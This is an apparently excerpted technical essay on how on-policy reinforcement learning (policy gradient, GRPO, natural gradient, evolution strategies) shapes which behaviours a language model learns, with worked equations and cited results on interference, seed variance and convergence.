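Each policy in the table beats the one above it by an average of 1/12 per game, and the first beats the last by the same margin. A fixed measure of skill would have to rise four times and end where it began, which is impossible. Larger steps make the problem worse, because each one moves the policy slightly further from the centre. The policy's average payoff against a copy of itself is always 0. Against an opponent that never changed, each policy would have a fixed score. For example, paper would always be the best move against an opponent that played rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each.

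Self-play cycles here because no move is best overall, but it need not cycle in a game where stronger players consistently beat weaker ones.

GRPO can create a similar contest inside a single batch. To keep a model's answers varied, developers sometimes reward an answer for differing from the others in its group. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that with such rewards, subtracting the group's average gives each answer credit for lowering the rewards of the others. They describe this as self-play with shared parameters. For some of these rewards, such as quality multiplied by distance from the other answers, the update is not the gradient of any function when the group has more than two answers.

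Some updates climb a fixed function that nobody intended. Gao and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of survey answers in different countries. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected update, which credits each answer with its full effect on the group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

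Whether a policy's score depends on the policies that came before it was one of the questions taken from Demski's features of selection. The score is a fixed function of the parameters, whatever the update does with it, under these conditions:

- The environment responds to each action in the same way throughout training and keeps nothing from earlier episodes.
- The reward rule stays the same. Any reward model is frozen, or the current policy alone determines it.
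- Opponents never change, or they are always exact copies of the current policy. With exact copies the score may say little about skill, like the constant 0 in rock-paper-scissors.
- The program picks tasks with fixed probabilities, or by an unchanging rule that uses only the current policy's success rates.
- If the score includes a KL penalty, the reference policy and the weight of the penalty stay the same.

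## How the current policy decides what is reinforced

A fixed expected reward determines how good each policy is, but not how quickly training finds a better one. In on-policy training, that speed depends heavily on the current policy, because an update changes a behaviour roughly in proportion to how often the policy already produces it.

### Probability times advantage

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and give each answer a its own parameter z_a, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

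π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising z_a by a small amount δ raises π(a) by π(a)(1 − π(a))δ and lowers the probability of every other answer b by π(a)π(b)δ. Multiplying each change by that answer's reward and adding them up gives the change in expected reward:

π(a) [r(a) − Σ_b π(b) r(b)] δ

The bracket is the answer's advantage, A(a), so:

∂J/∂z_a = π(a) A(a)

If one answer has a probability of 0.5, another has a probability of 0.001, and both have the same advantage, the first answer's logit rises 500 times as fast as the second's. An excellent answer that the policy almost never gives can therefore become less likely relative to a good one that it gives more often.

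*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so its average reward is 0.149. The best action has the largest advantage, 0.851 against 0.751 for the second best. But the second-best action is five times as likely, so its logit rises more than four times as fast. Once it dominates the policy, the best action gains on it slowly because their rewards differ by only 0.1. The policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a run from a worse starting point, in which the policy spent about eight million iterations near a suboptimal action.

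With exact gradients and a separate logit for each action, the policy eventually reaches the best action, and a bad start only delays this. If the gradients are sampled instead, the policy can also get stuck on a bad action permanently.

### How long a rare behaviour takes to learn

Learning time is easiest to calculate with two answers, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. Let a single parameter θ set the probability of the right answer, p = σ(θ), so that J = p. Suppose also that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous. With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

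The policy gradient moves θ at a rate of p(1 − p), the derivative of p. Supervised training on the right answer moves θ at a rate of 1 − p, the derivative of log p. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies rather than the distance between their parameters. In this example, that means dividing the policy gradient by p(1 − p), so θ moves at a constant rate of 1.

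In each case, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ. Integrating 1 / (dp/dt) from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the learning times:

policy gradient: 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

supervised: 2 − 1/(1 − p₀) + log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

natural policy gradient: log((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The table also includes GRPO with very large groups, which follows the arcsine function instead of p.

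| Method | Speed of p | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | p²(1 − p)² | 1,013 | 13.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups | (p(1 − p))^1.5 | 63.2 | 5.3 |
| Supervised training | p(1 − p)² | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Natural policy gradient | p(1 − p) | 6.9 | 2.2 |

The policy gradient's speed has two factors of p. One comes from the logistic curve, which is nearly flat when p is small, and supervised training has it too. The other arises because the policy has to produce the right answer before training can reinforce it.

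The probability takes about half of the 1,013 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.002, and about 905 units to reach 1 percent. A graph of this run would stay nearly flat for most of its length, as if training were failing, and then rise steeply. If the probability starts at 0.1, the policy gradient takes only about four times as long as supervised training.

### Groups that give no signal

These times assume exact gradients, but in practice a behaviour has to appear in the samples before training can reinforce it. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 99.2 percent of groups of eight answers (0.999⁸ = 0.992). If it is the only way to earn a reward, every answer in such a group scores 0. The group's average is then also 0, so every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

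A group also gives no signal when all eight answers are correct, but then there is little left to learn. At a success rate of 10 percent, 43 percent of groups of eight give no signal, compared with less than 1 percent at a success rate of 50 percent.

GRPO gives a rare success a large weight. A single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65 because the group's standard deviation is small. But the average update over all groups, including those with no correct answer, is still only about 2.6 times the policy gradient when the success probability p is 0.001.

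Groups without signal are common in practice. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems made for reinforcement learning, and it solved fewer than half. When they trained it on a single hard problem, it often got no reward until it happened to succeed once, and then it learned quickly. They also tried to produce more successes by rewarding randomness in the choice of tokens and by loosening the clipping limit. Both methods made the model's output far more random without making noticeably more hard problems solvable.

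### Selection among behaviours

The natural policy gradient turns out to be a model of natural selection. With one logit per answer, its correction for KL divergence cancels the factor π(a), and each logit moves at a rate equal to its advantage:

dz_a/dt = A(a)

The logarithm of π(a) is z_a minus a term shared by all the answers. That term changes at the average of the advantages under the policy, which is zero. So log π(a) also changes at the rate A(a), and therefore:

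dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [r(a) − r̄]

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. It describes a population in which types with above-average payoffs become more common and the rest become rarer. Action probabilities take the place of population shares, a correspondence that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in an idealised version of PPO with very small steps.

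A finite step of size η adds ηA(a) to each logit. This multiplies each probability by exp(ηA(a)) before the softmax rescales them to sum to 1. The average reward is the same for every answer and cancels in the rescaling, which leaves:

π_new(a) = π(a) exp(η r(a)) / Σ_b π(b) exp(η r(b))

For example, if three behaviours have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, one update with η = 1 changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, and a second changes them to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The probability of the best behaviour grows fastest in relative terms, but after two updates it is still lower than that of the second best because it started lower.

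The ordinary policy gradient has a factor of π(a) that the replicator equation lacks, which favours common behaviours further. Two behaviours with equal rewards keep the same ratio under the replicator equation, but under the policy gradient the ratio shifts towards the more common one while both rewards are above average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the best-scoring parts of a mixture.

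The extra factor also makes it hard to revive a behaviour that has become rare. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with a coin-matching game whose opponent played heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third option that always lost. It saw the payoffs of all its options in every round, so the results were not affected by unlucky sampling. The policy gradient was slow to return to tails after the switch. Its shortfall against the best single option grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of the discrete replicator rule stayed constant.

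The replicator equation describes selection in a fairly literal sense, but the competitors are behaviours inside one policy, and each behaviour's current probability is its share of the population. A model that always answered 408 would score perfectly on the multiplication prompt. Training gets there by sampling 408 from the current model and making it more common, without building that perfect model separately and testing it. A behaviour with zero probability would stay at zero, whatever reward it might have earned. Training therefore lacks one of Demski's features of selection, the ability to produce any candidate directly.

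The difference is harder to see when the behaviour is as broad as a character. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. Each question carried the label A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on B questions, although the two sets contained the same questions. When the researchers trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

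One could have predicted this result by asking which character scores best on the training questions, but only because fine-tuning had already put both characters into the policy. A third character who answered correctly under either label would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the mixture contained no such character and training did not create one. Barzdukas and colleagues built the characters to be easy to tell apart, and they caution that natural failures may look quite different.

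### When behaviours share parameters

The model's answers to B questions changed although no B question appeared in the reinforcement learning. A table with a separate logit for every answer to every prompt could not do this. In a neural network, prompts share parameters, so an update on one affects the others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the size of the effect for a small step on answer y to prompt x:

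Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η A(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

The dot product is positive when changing the parameters to make one answer more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative when it makes the other less likely. A behaviour can therefore spread or die out because of rewards on prompts where it never occurred. The replicator equation no longer holds for each prompt separately, even with the natural policy gradient, unless the network can adjust every probability independently.

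In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out what happens when conflicts of this kind combine with on-policy sampling. (The name comes from a diagram that looks a little like a ray fish.) Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation, action 2 is right in the second, and a right action earns 1. The probabilities of acting correctly are:

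p₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)  p₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

The shared parameter θ₃ is a general preference for action 1, so raising it helps in the first situation and hurts in the second. Writing g for p(1 − p), the policy gradient of p₁ + p₂ gives:

dp₁/dt = g₁(2g₁ − g₂)  dp₂/dt = g₂(2g₂ − g₁)

If g₂ is more than twice g₁, the policy gets worse in the first situation while it improves in the second. For example, with p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.3, p₁ changes at a rate of −0.005 and p₂ at +0.078. Supervised training from the same point improves both, at rates of 0.057 and 0.095. The conflict over θ₃ is just as strong in supervised training, but there the policy can get worse only in the situation where it already does better.

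The difference arises because each situation's gradient is scaled by a factor that depends on the current success rate, u. As in the learning-time example, this factor is u(1 − u) for on-policy learning and 1 − u for supervised training. Once the policy has mastered one situation and its success rate in the other is close to zero, both on-policy gradients are close to zero, so overall performance barely changes for a long time.

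Schaul and colleagues measured the flatness of a plateau by the rate of improvement at its slowest point. When that rate was about 10⁻⁴, a run took ten times as long as one in which both success rates rose together. In simulations that began with low success rates, 20 percent of on-policy runs crossed a plateau where improvement slowed to a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. They also calculated that about 59 percent of starting points with both success rates very close to zero lie in a region where one rate rises and the other falls.

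Removing either ingredient removed the problem. Using separate networks for the two situations, or a table, eliminated the conflict. Choosing actions uniformly at random, or training on the right answers, broke the link between success and gradient strength. With eight situations and eight actions, the policy typically learned a few situations first, then the rest one at a time, with each plateau much longer than the last. The researchers note that many large reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, possibly because common engineering practices reduce the conflict.

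### Interference in language models

Qu and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They collected 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and trained it on these alone or mixed with easier ones.

| Training problems | Success rate per attempt on the hard problems |
|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% |

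Easy problems use up samples, so dilution could explain some of this fall. A smaller experiment trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. Progress on the hard problem was much slower when the easy problem was unrelated to it than when the two were closely related, although the model's initial success rate was similar on both easy problems. Dilution would have been the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that shared parameters play a role.

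Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct solutions that several models had produced before reinforcement learning. As training raised average accuracy, the models became less and less likely to produce many of these solutions. One family of models initially solved problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems and gradually replaced code. Code had been more accurate on one of the test sets, but the switch to ordinary language carried over to it, and accuracy fell on the problems better suited to code.

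Within a single problem, too, common solutions gain the most. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked the correct answers to each of 800 training problems from most to least probable before training. The higher an answer ranked, the more likely GRPO was to reinforce it, and GRPO rarely raised the probability of the rarest answers.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Several recent methods try to offset the factor of p. The simplest one changes which problems the model trains on. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for losing the starting model's answers. Single-attempt accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, and the models generally remained able to solve a wider range of problems.

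A second approach changes the weight of each sample. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) multiplies each term of the policy gradient by σ(−A log π(a)). This gate is close to 1 for a rare success, close to 0 for a rare failure and about one half for common actions. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) proves that a gate based on probability alone cannot suppress rare failures without also suppressing rare successes.

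When a learner classified handwritten digits and was told only whether each guess was right, the gate closed about half the gap between the policy gradient and supervised training. Drawing more guesses per image did not let the ordinary policy gradient catch up, so noise was not the only cause of the gap. But the gate at most doubles the weight of a rare success relative to a common one, which does little to offset a factor of 1,000. Mei and Osband proved that the gate helps the policy escape bad starting points faster when each action has its own logit. They also constructed a case with shared parameters in which training with the gate can settle on a suboptimal policy.

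Much larger corrections are possible. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times the gradient of p. For each prompt, they average the gradients of the successful answers alone, much as in the training that Davis and Recht analysed. With N samples, the average update is the policy gradient multiplied by:

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

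The numerator is the chance of at least one success. When p is 0.001, the factor is about 8 with eight samples and about 641 with 1,024 samples, compared with 1,000 for supervised training.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where an untrained classifier guesses right about once in a thousand tries. The basic policy gradient made hardly any progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image. With enough guesses, their method closely matched supervised training.

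If all the samples fail, this method makes no update either, because there is no success to reweight. Qu and colleagues made success more likely by giving the model the opening of a human-written solution to a hard problem and rewarding it for finishing the solution correctly. The model trained on its own continuations, not on the human text, and also practised the same problems without help. With about 1,000 easy problems in the training mixture, its success rate on the unaided hard problems was 14.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent when trained without the openings.

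## How chance in sampling can decide the final policy

Training programs estimate the policy gradient from sampled answers, so two runs with the same reward rule and starting policy sample different answers and make different updates. They then draw their next answers from different policies, so a small early difference can grow. If the gradient were computed exactly, both runs would take identical steps and finish with the same policy.

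### Exact gradients can be very slow

Even without chance in sampling, it isn't obvious that the policy gradient finds the best policy, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's parameters. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory for tabular softmax policies, which have a separate logit for every action in every state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on such a policy reaches the global optimum in the limit. Later work showed that the shortfall after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a constant that depends on the task.

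Li and colleagues proved that this constant can be enormous. They constructed tasks with at most three actions per state, rewards between −1 and 1, and a starting policy that chooses all actions equally often. With N states, step size η and discount factor γ, getting within 0.07 of the best average value takes at least this many steps:

(c₁/η) × N^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter. Each task centers on a chain of key states, and each state's learning time is at least about that of the state two places earlier raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constant factors, if the first two states each took 1,000 steps to learn, the next two would each take about 32,000, the next two 5.6 million, and the next two 13 billion.

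These tasks are artificial, and an ordinary task may be much easier. The natural policy gradient avoids the problem because the number of steps it needs does not depend on the number of states. It is clearly the better method when gradients are exact, but it can be the worse one when they are estimated from samples.

### An unlucky first choice

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studies a task with two actions, a good one that always earns 1 and a bad one that always earns 0. The policy picks the good action with probability p = σ(θ). With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the natural policy gradient raises θ by 1 at every step, so p rises from 0.5 to above 0.99 in five steps.

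In the sampled version, the policy picks one action and the program changes θ by:

(1 − b)/p after the good action  b/(1 − p) after the bad action

The number b is the baseline. Dividing by an action's probability makes up for how rarely that action is sampled, and the average change is 1 for any value of b.

Now let b = −1 and start at θ = 0, where both actions have a probability of one half. Sampling the good action changes θ by +4, and sampling the bad action changes it by −2. The average change is +1, which is correct, but each run gets only one of the two changes. The bad action's reward of 0 is above the baseline of −1, so sampling it makes it more likely.

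After one bad choice, θ is −2 and the probability of choosing badly again is 0.881. After two, θ is −3.14 and the probability is 0.958. The chance that the policy picks the bad action forever is the product of these probabilities:

0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × 0.994 × … ≈ 0.41

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product levels off above zero. In 41 percent of runs, the policy never tries the good action.

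A run can also fail after a good first choice. That choice raises θ to 4, which leaves the bad action with a probability of 1.8 percent. If the policy picks the bad action next, dividing by that small probability changes θ by −55.6, and the good action's probability drops below 10⁻²². Runs of this kind bring the total failure rate to about 42 percent.

In simulations with the same baseline, Chung and colleagues found that the share of runs that settled on the bad action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent across three increasing step sizes. Subtracting a baseline of −1 adds 1 to each reward, so the updates are the same as in a task with rewards of 2 and 1 and no baseline.

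Programs usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise, but in this example its value also determines whether runs can fail. With any fixed b between 0 and 1, both updates raise θ and every run succeeds. The least noisy baseline is not always the safest. In a task with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the lowest variance lets some runs settle on the 0.7 action. A noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, because only the best action's reward exceeds it.

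They traced the failures to on-policy sampling, in which a bad update produces a worse policy, which supplies worse data. One remedy is to sample from a different policy that keeps trying every action, and to reweight the results. They proved that this works for any bounded baseline if the chance of trying each action doesn't shrink too fast. This remedy is less practical for a language model, since randomly chosen tokens would almost never form an answer.

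Chung and colleagues concluded that treating reinforcement learning as optimising a black-box function J(θ) may not be enough, because the current parameters affect the data and, through it, all later parameters. In their example, J is fixed and has no suboptimal local peak, yet someone who knew J, the starting policy and the update rule could still give only probabilities for the possible outcomes.

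### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this kind of failure into a general test. Suppose that by chance the policy picks the same action a at every step. The committal rate measures how quickly the updates then push the probability of a towards 1:

κ(a) = the largest α for which 1 − π_t(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α

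If the probability of choosing another action shrinks faster than every power of 1/t, κ is infinite. The critical value of κ is 1. If that probability is 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of picking a at each of the first n steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and falls to zero, so the policy is certain to try another action eventually. If it is 1/(t + 1)², the product is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below one half. Mei and colleagues proved that a method can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate κ is at most 1 for every worse action.

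Researchers compared three methods on tasks with a single decision and positive rewards. One of them, the normalised policy gradient, divides the gradient by its length so that steps do not shrink where the objective is nearly flat.

| | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient | Normalised policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall with exact gradients | Shrinks like 1/t | Shrinks exponentially | Shrinks exponentially |
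| Committal rate | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| With on-policy samples | Converges to the best action | Can fail | Can fail |

The plain policy gradient is safer because its sampled updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. In the two-action task, a bad choice changes θ by only −p, which is tiny once the good action has become rare, so the policy is slow to abandon that action. The chance that the policy has made only bad choices is about 7 percent after 10 steps and 0.06 percent after 1,000, and keeps falling towards zero. With the natural policy gradient, this chance stays at 41 percent. The same small factor p also makes the plain method slow to learn a rare behaviour.

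Mei and colleagues proved that this is a general trade-off. A method that is certain to reach the best policy has no chance of converging faster than 1/t. The theorem covers methods that commit to the best action and to at least one worse action at the same rate, and for which picking the best action every time makes that action at least as likely as any other history would. A method can avoid the trade-off by using a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, but this requires knowing those rewards in advance.

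The proofs assume that an action always earns the same reward, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. A program that checks arithmetic satisfies this assumption, but human ratings don't.

Mei and colleagues' remedy is to run several independent learners and keep the best. If one run fails 42 percent of the time, five runs all fail only 1.3 percent of the time. They also offer the trade-off as an explanation for why practical algorithms such as PPO, which grew out of the natural policy gradient, often need several attempts. Keeping the best of several finished runs is selection in Demski's sense, even if each run steers.

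A suitable baseline can also ensure that a single run reaches the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient does so with probability 1 if the program subtracts the policy's true average reward and controls the step size. In the two-action task, this baseline starts at 0.5, and the first update is +1 whichever action the policy picks. The variance of the updates is still unbounded, so the paper attributes the improvement to less aggressive updates. GRPO's group average estimates the same baseline, but the estimate is noisy when groups are small.

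### Guarantees in the limit

The plain policy gradient turned out to be more robust than its early theory suggested. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that the method reaches the best action with probability 1, even with noisy rewards, if the fixed step size is small enough. They also gave a convergence rate of 1/t. According to Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Baudry and colleagues later found a small flaw in the argument for that rate, and the corrected rate is probably slightly worse.

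*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size. The main step of the proof shows that the policy cannot end up sampling only one action. If it did, the probabilities of the other actions would add up to a finite total over the whole run. Each update to the favoured action's logit is proportional to the probability of the others, so these updates would have a finite total too. Every logit would then stay bounded, so every action would keep some minimum probability and be sampled infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

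The guarantee holds only in the limit, as the paper's simulations show. Each run had four actions and lasted a million steps. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best action at the end, and at 1,000, three were. In theory, these runs will eventually recover.

Theorems about finite runs are much weaker. In *A Lyapunov Analysis*, Lattimore bounds the total reward lost over n steps, provided the step size is no larger than:

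Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(nk))

Here k is the number of actions, and Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best reward and a worse one. Suppose that one of 100 actions earns 1, another earns 0.99 and the rest earn 0. For a run of a million steps, the formula limits the step size to about 0.000000045. Together, those steps can move a logit by at most 0.045, so a policy that began with equal probabilities would still pick the best action only about 1 percent of the time.

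A larger step size speeds up learning but makes the final policy depend more on chance. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analysed a continuous-time approximation of tasks like this one, with two good actions of nearly equal value and many poor ones. Both good actions gain probability as the poor ones lose it, but one gets ahead by chance. Unless the step size is very small, the policy gives that action almost all the probability before it has sampled enough rewards to tell which of the two is better. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that in the same approximation the policy still converges to the best action eventually, at any constant step size. They also bounded the reward lost in a finite run when steps are small, but the bound contains a term that grows exponentially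 with the number of actions.

The limit theorems for noisy rewards also assume that no two actions have the same average reward. When two actions tie, the policy gradient tends to favour the one the policy already takes more often, and Mei, Zhong and colleagues argue that one of them eventually dominates. Suppose a model can compute 17 × 24 equally reliably by rounding 17 up to 20 or by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. Both methods earn the same average reward, so one run might end up always rounding and another always splitting, both with perfect scores.

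Even the conditions that guarantee eventual success don't hold for a large language model. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts and answers, the number of possible answers is enormous, and training stops after a limited number of updates, which often follow a rule other than the plain policy gradient. Researchers therefore have to measure how much its training runs differ.

### Differences between random seeds

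A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the tokens it samples. Researchers have recently repeated several language-model runs with different seeds, and the average scores are usually close.

One of the cleanest comparisons comes from *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to find the right place to click on a screen. It started three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint and tested them without any randomness. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order and the sampled answers. On three tests, the best and worst runs differed by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points.

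Results on mathematics are similar. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports averages between 49.5 and 50.2 percent for three GRPO runs, and in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) the standard deviation across three runs was below half a point for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Runs differed somewhat more on longer tasks. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to carry out machine-learning projects, and its three runs succeeded on 46.8 to 48.8 percent of familiar kinds of task and 42 to 44 percent of unfamiliar ones.

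Some of the variation between runs comes from the tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical runs of a software agent and attributed most of the differences on individual benchmarks to the small number of test tasks.

Similar averages can hide larger differences in what the models do. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code. In one setting, accuracy was 61.7 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, while the rate of failures from exceeding computing limits was 17.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.3. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives results for three GRPO runs of a seven-billion-parameter model on problems from a mathematics competition:

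| Seed | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

The run with the lowest single-attempt accuracy solved the most problems when given many attempts. The competition has few problems, so part of the difference may be noise.

Language-model runs with different seeds may produce more similar results than the two-action example suggests, because they start from capable models, average over many prompts and subtract a sensible baseline. The starting model can matter much more than the seed. When *WinDOM* skipped the supervised stage and ran GRPO directly on a base model, badly formatted answers dominated the early rewards, and accuracy never rose above 30 percent.

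Most of these comparisons use three runs from one shared checkpoint, which is enough to estimate ordinary variation but not to find rare failures. If a method failed in one run out of ten, all three runs would look normal 73 percent of the time.

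## Evolution strategies and population-based training

GRPO and the other updates described so far reward sampled answers or actions and never compare complete policies. Evolution strategies and population-based training score each complete model, which brings them closer to selection in Demski's sense. Evolution strategies test many slightly altered copies of one model and move it towards the copies that did well. Population-based training runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. In both methods, each model still generates the data that determine its score.

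### One update from four copies

An evolution strategy starts from a model with parameters θ, the centre, and repeats these steps:

1. Make n copies of the model and add random noise to every parameter. Copy i has parameters θ + wε_i, where ε_i is a list of independent standard normal numbers and w sets the size of the noise.
2. Run each copy for one or more full episodes and record its reward F_i.
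3. Move the centre towards the copies that scored well: θ_new = θ + (α/(nw)) Σ_i F_i ε_i, where α is the step size.
4. Discard the copies and begin again from the new centre.

This example uses the two-decision task, in which expected reward is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂). The centre is (0, 0), where expected reward is 0.25, and w and α are both 1. The scores below are exact expected rewards, so they contain no noise.

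| Copy | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.455 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.197 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0.167 |
| D | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.143 |

The update, (0.068, 0.046), moves the centre a short way towards copy A and raises expected reward to 0.264. Copy A scored much higher, but the program does not keep it, and the new centre is a model the program has never tested.

Implementations of evolution strategies for language models usually subtract the population's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. In a large population, this changes the length of the average step but not its direction.

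### Averaging over nearby models

The copies form a cloud around the centre, and the update estimates the gradient of the cloud's average score:

J_w(θ) = E[J(θ + wε)]

The derivation uses the same log-derivative identity as the policy gradient. Write x for the parameters of a copy and p(x; θ) for the probability density of drawing it. Moving θ moves the cloud, but a copy with given parameters x keeps the same expected reward, so only the density changes:

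∇J_w(θ) = E[J(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]

For normal noise, log p(x; θ) is −‖x − θ‖²/(2w²) plus a constant. Its gradient is (x − θ)/w², which equals ε/w, and therefore:

∇J_w(θ) = (1/w) E[J(θ + wε) ε]

Step 3 replaces this expectation with an average over n copies. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes J_w as a blurred version of the original objective. The policy gradient gets its variety from randomness in the actions, while an evolution strategy gets it from randomness in the parameters.

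Blurring can change which model is best. Suppose a model has one parameter and J has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one with height 1 and width 0.1 and the other with height 0.8 and width 1. With w = 0.3, the average of J over the cloud is 0.32 when the cloud is centred on the taller peak and 0.77 when it is centred on the lower one. J_w is therefore higher for a good model whose neighbours also score well than for a slightly better one whose neighbours score poorly.

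Blurring can also create a slope where J is flat. For example, suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, which is 408 only when its single parameter θ is above 0. At θ = −1, both J and its gradient are 0. But with w = 1, 16 percent of the copies have a parameter above 0 and answer correctly, so the slope of J_w is 0.24. The update therefore moves the centre towards an answer it never gives, which the policy gradient cannot do.

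These differences disappear when the noise is small enough. In a model with d parameters, the noise in one copy has a length of about w√d. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the expected update converges to the ordinary gradient of J as models grow, provided that w shrinks faster than 1/√d and mild smoothness conditions hold. If w shrinks at exactly that rate, higher derivatives of J still affect the update, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can diverge.

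In the convergent case, scoring whole models and reinforcing sampled actions are two ways of estimating the same gradient. With exact gradients and small steps, both methods would follow the same path. An algorithm that scores whole models can therefore still direct how a model's parameters change.

### From simulated robots to language models

Evolution strategies date from the 1960s. Salimans and colleagues revived them for neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Their method beat published results for A3C, a policy gradient algorithm, on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28. It needed three to ten times as much game experience but less computation for each game. On the robot tasks, it sometimes needed less experience than a strong policy gradient method and sometimes about eight times as much.

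The main advantage of evolution strategies was speed on many machines. The machines share random seeds, so each can reconstruct the others' noise and they need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. The method also suits long episodes, because the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate grows with the number of actions, while an evolution strategy adds noise only once to each copy of the policy.

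Evolution strategies work only if the altered copies of the network behave differently. If all the copies score the same, their scores give no information about which direction of change is better, just as a GRPO group with identical rewards gives no signal. On some Atari games, altered networks tended to take one action regardless of what was on the screen, until researchers changed how the networks normalised their inputs.

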